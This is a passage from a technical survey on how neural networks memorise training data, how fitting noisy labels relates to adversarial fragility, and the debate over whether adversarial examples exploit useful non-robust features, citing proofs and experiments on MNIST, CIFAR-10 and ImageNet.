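One of their findings seems to contradict Feldman. Some kinds of regularisation, especially dropout, which switches off random units during training, made networks much worse at fitting random labels without lowering their accuracy on real data, which suggests that networks don't need to memorise. Feldman replies that nearly all of these regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%. Given this gap of about 20 points between training and test accuracy, they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the techniques prevented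 a near-perfect fit, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

When Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST data that included noisy examples, they needed a larger network to get the best accuracy on held-out digits. They suggested that extra capacity lets a network store the noise without interfering with the rest of what it learns.

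### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Someone learning English verbs can get "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study when one network can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

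Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden list of weights w* defines the rule: the label is +1 if the weighted sum w*·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction 1 − ε of the training examples follow the rule, and the rest are "facts" whose labels are set by coin toss. The learner is not told which examples are facts, so the training data are the same as data with label noise, and only the grading differs. Farné and colleagues measure the learner's error on the training facts as well as on new inputs, where the rule gives the right answer.

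A linear classifier cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If it found the hidden weights exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, and adjusting the weights to fit the facts would move them away from the rule.

A sufficiently wide model can avoid this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide two-layer network in which training adjusts only the output weights. To answer on a new input, it compares the input with every training example and adds up the results, with a learned weight for each example. The comparison depends on a similarity ρ, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones when d is large. A simple version is

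K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The linear term captures the many weak similarities between inputs, which are enough to recover the rule. In the second term, ρ² is 1 when an input is compared with its own stored copy but only about 1/d when it is compared with an unrelated one. The model can therefore use this term to correct its answer on a stored fact while hardly changing its answers elsewhere.

The balance between the terms matters. If training minimises the squared error, the best ratio is

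μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

or about 1.03 when 10% of the examples are facts. At this ratio the model recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as the method can under any setting. With 2.2 training examples per input dimension, its error on the rule is 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible learner. If the linear term is stronger than this, the model needs regularisation to learn the rule equally well, and then it forgets some of the facts. If it is weaker, the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

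However, as the number of examples per dimension, α, grows, the method's error on the rule falls only as 1/√α, while the best possible learner's falls as 1/α. More regularisation does not improve the rate, so the need to memorise does not cause the slowdown. It is not known whether some network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats and dogs kept their true labels, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were automobiles labelled by coin toss. After training a four-layer convolutional network, they froze everything except its last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs, the network still reproduced the assigned label for every automobile. With random, untrained features, the most accurate setting failed to reproduce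 a substantial share of the automobile labels. However, automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so memorising their labels is probably easier than memorising a wrong label for one dog among many similar dogs.

### How much models can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the storage capacity of GPT-type language models. They trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold about 675 megabytes. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored less about the particular training set and began to generalise.

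The figure depends on the set-up. In a similar test with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers, the network design that language models use. This is how much the models stored in those runs, not an upper limit.

Image generators go through a comparable change, but they memorise whole images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes new ones by starting from pure noise. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained such models on subsets of increasing size from four image collections and compared each output with the training images and with other outputs. As the training set grew, the share of copies fell and the share of new images rose. At intermediate sizes, the models also repeatedly produced a few images that were not in the training set.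 Larger models kept copying at larger training set sizes, as expected if copying stops when a model runs out of capacity to store images.

In a toy version, the training data were points on a circle. The model reproduced the training points when there were only two, but with a thousand it generated points all the way round, so it had learned the circle. Each output from such a generator is either a copy or something new, and in that sense copying and generalising do compete.

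A classifier can memorise exceptions and apply a rule at the same time, as the network with the automobiles did. The critique's first premise is true, but evidence that a network has memorised examples does not show that it has failed to learn a rule. To show that it has failed, a critic has to test it on new cases where the rule applies and the memorised examples don't help.

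## How fitting noisy labels makes a network easy to fool

Test accuracy measures performance only on inputs drawn from the data source. A network could therefore fit wrong labels, lose little accuracy, and still be easy to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Several proofs and experiments show that this happens, and they are the best support for the critique's second premise, that tiny changes fool networks because networks fit noise.

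The case needs a measure of how easy a classifier is to fool. Let f be the classifier, D the data distribution and γ the largest change that an adversary may make, and write B_γ(x) for the set of all inputs within γ of x. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, define the adversarial error as

R_adv,γ(f; D) = Pr[f(z) ≠ y for some z in B_γ(x)]

where (x, y) is a fresh example from D. When γ = 0, this is the ordinary error on new data. One minus the adversarial error is the robust accuracy. Most of the experiments on images limit the change to each pixel, so γ = 0.01 means that no pixel may change by more than 0.01.

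### A wrong label near every input

Sanyal and colleagues prove that a few wrong labels can make any perfectly fitted classifier fragile if the data form clusters. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least a share c₂/k, and that all the inputs in a ball have the same true class. Draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η. If

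m ≥ (k / ηc₂) ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f that fits all m labels has

R_adv,2ρ(f; D) ≥ c₁

The proof bounds the chance that a ball contains no mislabelled training example. Each training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/k. The chance that none of the m examples does so is therefore at most exp(−ηc₂m/k), which the condition on m makes no larger than δ/k. Summing this bound over the k balls shows that the chance that at least one ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ. If every ball has one, an adversary can move any input in a ball onto that ball's mislabelled example, which is at most 2ρ away. The classifier has fitted the wrong label there, so it misclassifies the moved input.

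For example, take ten balls that each contain a tenth of the data, so that c₁ = c₂ = 1. With 1% of the labels flipped and 95% confidence,

m ≥ (10 / 0.01) ln(10 / 0.05) ≈ 5,300

About 53 of these examples have wrong labels, which is enough to raise the adversarial error to 100%. The ordinary error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at those 53 points, and a new random input will practically never be one of them.

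This theorem formalizes the picture of small gibbon regions close to ordinary pandas. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) had already reached the similar conclusion that, with any amount of label noise, the points an interpolating classifier misclassifies come arbitrarily close to every input as the training data grows without limit.

### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced the effect in a real network with a very simple task. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and either all black (every pixel −1) or all white (every pixel +1). Nakkiran added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

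A simple linear classifier can separate black images from white ones perfectly even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

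Nakkiran argues that the network finds the right boundary early and then has to distort it to fit the wrong labels. A mislabelled white image differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in faint pixel noise, so the network's output has to change steeply over a very short distance. The Lipschitz constant measures this steepness as the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it.

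The pixel noise is as necessary as the wrong labels, because without it all white images would be identical, and no network can give two labels to the same image. Sanyal and colleagues varied both kinds of noise in a similar task. They made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With a lot of pixel noise, it fitted all the wrong labels, and over a range of flip rates its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

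Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in a two-dimensional projection of the network's last layer, most of the altered images that fooled the network lay close to mislabelled training images, as the proof would suggest. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. On the full MNIST data, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as they randomised more labels.

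However, the theorem explains only part of the result on the squares. Every white image lies within 0.1 of pure white and every black one within 0.1 of pure black, so k = 2 and ρ = 0.1. With 10% wrong labels, 74 images are enough to guarantee that changes of 0.2 will fool any classifier that fits every label. Changes of 0.01, twenty times smaller, fooled the ResNet18. Something about how the network fits wrong labels must explain the difference.

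### Training on altered images

If fitted noise makes networks fragile, a method that makes them robust should leave some of the noise unfitted. The most widely used such method is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary average loss with the loss under the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ′; θ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all xᵢ′ in B_γ(xᵢ)

At each step, the program searches for a change to the image that raises the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps and returns to the nearest allowed image whenever it leaves B_γ(xᵢ). To fit a wrong label when trained this way, a network has to give the wrong answer throughout the ball around the image, which is hard if correctly labelled images are close by.

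Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. They then trained one network normally and another of the same kind adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were random, but it still fitted about 8,000 random labels.

On real data, adversarial training leaves both unusual and mislabelled images unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, and found that the images only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average. This is consistent with Feldman's argument about rare examples and errors. In one series of networks, stronger adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95% to 82%. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of such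 losses to the failure to fit rare examples.

### Why an accurate linear fit can be fragile

Benign overfitting looks harmless because the fitted noise barely affects predictions on new data. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that it can still do great harm under attack. They study linear regression with more input dimensions than training examples, where the predictor is the exact fit with the smallest weights. The standard risk R_std is its expected squared distance from the true function on a fresh input. The adversarial risk R_adv is the same quantity after an adversary has moved the input by a length of at most α. If ŵ is the list of fitted weights,

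α²E‖ŵ‖² + R_std ≤ R_adv ≤ 2(α²E‖ŵ‖² + R_std)

How much an adversary can increase the error therefore depends on the length of ŵ. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and if the label noise is not too small, R_std goes to zero as the training set grows while R_adv goes to infinity. The true function has weights of bounded length, so it is robust.

A simplified example shows how a predictor can fit noisy labels, stay accurate on fresh inputs and still be easy to fool. The training set has 1,000 examples, whose labels contain noise of variance 1. Each input has 100,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with variance 0.0001. The predictor fits the noise in one label by using that example's irrelevant coordinates, whose squares add up to about 10. The smallest weights that do this have a squared length of about 1/10, so the combined weights for all 1,000 examples have a squared length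 of about 100. On a fresh input, these weights add a squared error of only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. But an adversary who moves the input by a length of 0.1 in the direction of the weights shifts the output by 0.1 × √100 = 1, which makes the squared error about a hundred times larger.

Without label noise, the exact fit is a projection of the true weights and can never be longer than they are, so it stays robust. Label noise is therefore a cause of the fragility in this model. Penalising large weights is not a complete remedy, because Hao and Zhang show that, under some further assumptions, no strength of penalty makes both risks small. They also extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose parameters hardly move during training.

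Yet fitting wrong labels does not always make a classifier easy to fool. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) analyse adversarial training of a linear classifier on two clouds of points, one for each class, with a small share of wrong labels. They prove that the classifier can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still have nearly the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial error.

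The conditions Chen and colleagues assume explain why their result does not contradict the others. The number of dimensions must exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples, so the examples lie very far apart. An attack on a new input can then almost never reach a mislabelled example, whereas in the clustered data of Sanyal and colleagues every input has one nearby. The two classes must also be far apart relative to the size of the attack. Chen and colleagues count only wrong answers, while Hao and Zhang measure how far a numerical output moves. Whether fitted noise does harm depends on how densely the training examples cover the space and how strong the true signal is.

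### Robustness needs more data

A classifier can also be fragile because it has learned chance features of its training inputs, as Ranade and Sahai's predictor did from a correctly labelled example. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs are θ* or −θ* plus random noise in each of d coordinates. The centre θ* has length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights has an ordinary error of at most 1%.

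It is not enough for robustness. If the weights are the average of n examples (with the signs of the second class reversed), each weight contains leftover noise of about σ/√n. An adversary who may change each coordinate by ε can use this noise to shift the output by about εdσ/√n. The output on an ordinary input is about d, so the classifier resists only if

n > ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d

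Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any method's adversarial error is close to 50%.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, an adversarially trained network similarly had almost perfect accuracy under attack on the training images, but only 47% on the test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof that more data does not help in every respect, because it can widen the gap in performance between adversarially trained models and ordinary ones.

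Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the adversarial error on test images throughout adversarial training. It reached its lowest point soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose while the error on training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest adversarial test error | At the end of training |
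|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping, the textbook remedy for overfitting, works here. Stopping at the best point brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. No other remedy did better on its own, including penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, offer a theoretical reason. In the cases they analyse, adversarial training gives a steeper and less accurate function than ordinary training when it is unregularised, but a smoother and more accurate one with the right amount of regularisation. Even so, early stopping lowers error on CIFAR-10 by only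 8 points, to 43%.

Two experiments from 2026 tie robust overfitting to memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes one that used training images a network cannot learn to classify robustly from general patterns. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images in training even after their labels were randomly shuffled, so it must have memorised them.

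Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed such images instead. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training, and dropped the hardest 10,000. Robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, whereas dropping the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. Dropping the hard images also lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, much as we would expect from Feldman's argument. So memorising hard examples does reduce robustness somewhat, but removing a fifth of the training set raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Most of the removed images are presumably unusual rather than mislabelled, so the experiment doesn't show how much cleaner labels would help.

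### Smooth fits need more parameters

The critique blames fragility on networks having more parameters than they need. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove something close to the opposite. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, p the number of parameters and σ² the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict. If a function's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε, then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

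(ε/σ) √(nd/p)

A network can fit n labels with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then of order √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55. A smooth fit, with a constant of order 1, needs about nd parameters, or roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L².

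Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate that 10 billion to 100 billion parameters are needed. The largest robustly trained networks at the time had about a billion.

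The bound gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Hao and Zhang's predictor has far more parameters than examples and is still fragile. The required number of parameters may also be smaller for other kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number proportional to n may be enough without the isoperimetry assumption.

Fitting noisy labels makes the error on new data higher than the training error, and for a smooth fit this gap remains under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a function with Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error R̂, and an adversary who can move inputs by a length of up to ρ. The adversarial error on new data then exceeds that on the training data by at least

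σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)²

Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the problem. Bubeck and Sellke cite the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as practical confirmation.

### How much fragility remains with correct labels

Sanyal and colleagues treat wrong labels as only part of the explanation. They write that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

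In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) drop the assumption that the data form clusters with a single class each. They prove that with enough examples, fitting noisy labels always produces an adversarial error of at least 25%. The number of examples required is proportional to the number of small balls needed to cover the data. They roughly estimate that MNIST would require 10⁷⁸⁴ images, although networks trained on 50,000 already show the effect. A better proof could not close this gap between theory and practice without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and remains robust. They conclude that the inductive bias of networks must make a wrong label affect a much larger region than fitting it requires.

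Human labelling errors reduced robustness less than random errors did. Three people had labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and the majority label was wrong for about 9% of images. A ResNet34 trained to fit these majority labels perfectly was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while one trained with the same share of random errors was clearly less robust. The images that people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, so they were probably unusual, with few other images nearby.

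This result is strong evidence against the second premise as an account of real networks. If wrong labels were the main reason that small changes fool image classifiers, going from the original labels to labels with 9% human errors should have made the network much easier to fool. Sanyal and colleagues found some errors in the original labels too, but those few can hardly matter much when thousands more make so little difference.

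Sanyal and colleagues propose a second cause, which doesn't require label noise. They argue that training favours boundaries that are too simple. In their example, one class's inputs lie in discs centred on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other's lie in discs centred on (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. If the discs have a radius of 0.346, a straight line separates the classes without error but passes within about 0.008 of some inputs. A staircase-shaped boundary also makes no errors and stays about 0.15 away from every disc.

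One experiment used more detailed labels to try to give a real network more complex decision boundaries. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into broader categories. One network learned only the categories. Another learned the 100 classes, and its scores were then added up within each category. The second network was harder to fool about the categories.

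## Adversarial examples that use real patterns in the data

Many images altered to fool one network also fool another trained on a different sample, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found this with networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. If overfitting made networks fragile, transfer between such networks should be rare.

### What transfer implies

Networks fooled by the same image also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a deep network, then tested a linear classifier on them, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. When both models misclassified an image, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would have produced a match about 11% of the time.

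Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged the outputs of twelve networks that started from different random parameters, which should cancel the quirks of any one network. But images altered to fool only one of the twelve still gave the average an error rate of 87.9%, close to the 91.1% for images altered to fool all of them. Unlike the networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, these twelve shared their training data, so they could have fitted the same noise.

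However, some reported transfer rates are too high. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that the usual test lets every pixel change by up to 16/255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. Changes that large can lower accuracy just by damaging the image. With a limit of 4/255, simple attacks transfer only weakly between ordinary networks.

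Nakkiran limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but counted an attack as transferring only if a newly trained network predicted the specific wrong class the attack targeted. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, succeeded 52.1% of the time. General damage to an image is very unlikely to produce the targeted class that often.

### Small changes that add up

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed starts with a single unit of a network. Its activation is the weighted sum w·x of its n inputs, so adding a change η to the inputs adds w·η to the activation. If no input may change by more than ε, the most damaging change shifts each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Then

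w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of the weights. The change to each input stays tiny, but its effect on the activation grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With a change of 8/255 in each value and an average weight of 0.05, the activation moves by

(8/255) × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

If every weight has size 0.05, a change of the same size with random signs typically moves the activation by only about 0.09, because most of the contributions cancel.

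Networks as a whole are not linear, but designers favour units that behave almost linearly because they make the network easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this leaves networks too linear to resist such changes. On their account, the images that fool a network fill broad regions rather than small pockets, because any large enough change in roughly the right direction will work. When they moved an image steadily along one such direction, the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range. Networks that learn similar weights for the same task would share these directions, which would explain why images that fool one network often fool another.

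"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea on logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s using one weight for each of 784 pixels. MNIST has roughly 12,000 training images of those two digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after each pixel was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people can still read the altered digits. The overfitting hypothesis predicts that a small, well-fitted model like this should be safe from such changes.

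The usual remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and model averaging, also gave no significant protection. Training a network on digits with random noise the same size as the adversarial perturbations left its error under attack between 86% and 90%, about the same as the 89.4% without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

The formula leaves out the size of the signal. A linear classifier can tell Nakkiran's black squares from white ones even if every pixel changes by 0.9, because the difference between the classes also adds up over the pixels. Having many inputs makes a classifier fragile only if its weights favour inputs on which the classes differ very little, and the formula does not explain why training would produce such weights.

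### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training chooses them because those inputs really do help to predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f(x) of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let Δ be the set of changes that an adversary may make, and E the average over the data distribution. A feature is

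- useful, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0;
- robustly useful, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, with the minimum over all δ in Δ;
- useful but non-robust, if it is useful but the worst allowed changes make this second average negative.

Suppose each image provides two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An adversary may change either measurement by 0.4. After scaling, the first has E[y·f(x)] = 0.89, which falls to 0.72 under attack, so it is robust. The second predicts the label better, with a value of 0.97, but under attack this falls to −0.97, which means the measurement usually points to the wrong animal.

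The most accurate classifier multiplies each measurement by its class average divided by its variance and adds the results, which gives the score 2x₁ + 80x₂. It is wrong about 0.0004% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that uses only the first measurement. But an adversary who shifts the second measurement by 0.4 towards the other class makes it wrong more than 99% of the time. This classifier was derived from the distributions, not from a training sample, so it cannot have overfitted.

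Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case of two normal distributions in many dimensions and prove that, for a given total variance, the most accurate classifier's loss rises least under attack when the data vary equally in all directions. Ordinary training does not avoid the directions in which the classifier is fragile, because using them lowers the average loss.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

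Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by building training sets in which the visible content no longer indicates the correct class.

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and altered the image slightly until the network favoured that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. A photograph of a dog might now have the label "frog" and still look like a dog to any person.
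4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the untouched test images with their true labels.

In one set, they chose the target at random for each image. In the other, they always chose the next class in a fixed order, so they labeled every dog "frog". They repeated both with Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
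|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network can beat that only if some of the patterns added to the images also predict labels in photographs that neither network trained on, so those patterns cannot be noise specific to the first network's training sample. Suppose the first network had learned only chance patterns, such as speckles that happened to appear in its training photographs of frogs. The altered images would contain those speckles, and the new network would learn that speckles mean "frog". But speckles would be unrelated to frogs in the test photographs, so the new network would do no better than guessing.

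The networks trained on the two altered sets also scored 55% and 44%, respectively, on the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues collected. The result is therefore not an artifact of the original test set, which researchers had used for years.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random targets. Before the attack, robust features such as shape are unrelated to the random labels. The attack shifts them very slightly towards the target class, and a network can learn from even a faint relation if nothing contradicts it. Goh trained a linear classifier on this set using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the real test images. Robust features therefore account for some of the 63.3%, perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect.

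The same test on the set with next-class targets gave 6.8%, which is below chance. In that set, the shape of a dog always goes with the label "frog", and the small changes to the images are too weak to undo that relation. A network that relied on shape would classify nearly every test image of a dog as a frog. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%. When they instead altered the images with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

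Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's parameters. It may well be copying the old network's features, but that would help on new photographs only if those features were good predictors.

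Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five collections of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They used random targets, so Goh's objection applies to this figure too.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

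Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not use features of this kind. The method attacks one ResNet18 using ten others trained on the same task. Each step changes the image to push the first network's prediction towards the target class while keeping the predictions of the other ten, on average, on the true class. These attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack, but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time.

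Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with next-class targets. A network trained on the non-transferring examples got 2.5% of the real test images right and gave the next class for 75.9%. It had learned only to match the visible content to the wrong labels. A network trained on examples from the standard attack got 23.7% right. Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7%, partly because they limited the total length of the change, while Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel. When Nakkiran limited the total length instead, accuracy was 33.2%.

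Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that removing a network's "bugs" would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples while useful non-robust features remain. They also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer. In an earlier test with five network designs, the designs that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they do not transfer to other networks and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

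Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, we can construct a non-robust feature that has the same value on every natural image and differs only on altered ones. Every data set therefore has non-robust features by that definition, so we learn nothing about a data set from the fact that it has them. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such features but replied that their experiment rules them out. If the useful part of a feature were robust, the attack could not have paired it with the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on the test set. The experiment is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the definition alone.

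### Taking the fragile features out

If non-robust features in the data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such a "robustified" dataset from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until both images produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label. In principle, the altered image contains only the features that the robust network uses.

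An ordinary network trained on this set got 85.4% of the real test images right, and 48.2% when attacks changed each image by a total length of 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs got 95.3% and 4.5%. With a set built from an ordinary network's activations instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The training method was the same in all three cases, so the difference must have come from the data.

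Overfitting may have played some part even here, since the network trained on the robustified set had 77.3% accuracy under attack on its training images and 62.5% on new images altered in the same way.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on robustified sets have only limited robustness against stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that such a network had 42.2% accuracy under changes of 3/255 per pixel, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. Under changes of 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

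Crawford and colleagues argue that robustified images still contain non-robust features. When they used the network trained on the robustified set to build another set the same way, the new images resembled those made from an ordinary network. The robustified set therefore shows that changing the data can make a network less fragile, but not how robust a network would be if all non-robust features were removed from its training data.

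### Whether these features deserve the name

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are useful beyond training with labels. They built one set of images from an ordinary network's features and another from a robust network's, then trained new networks on each set with three methods that do not use labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio across these three methods and training with labels was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods.

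They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features. This doesn't support the overfitting explanation, because the features still help networks trained with labels classify new photographs. Training without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels.

These features can also cause errors on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On 10.0% of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. When they removed the finest detail from the images in that 4.3%, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This suggests that fine detail caused some of the ordinary network's errors, although any two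 networks will disagree on some images.

Relying on these patterns does more harm when the images change, because a pattern that is real in one source of data can predict poorly in another. On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 88.6% accurate and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the test images were altered with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%.

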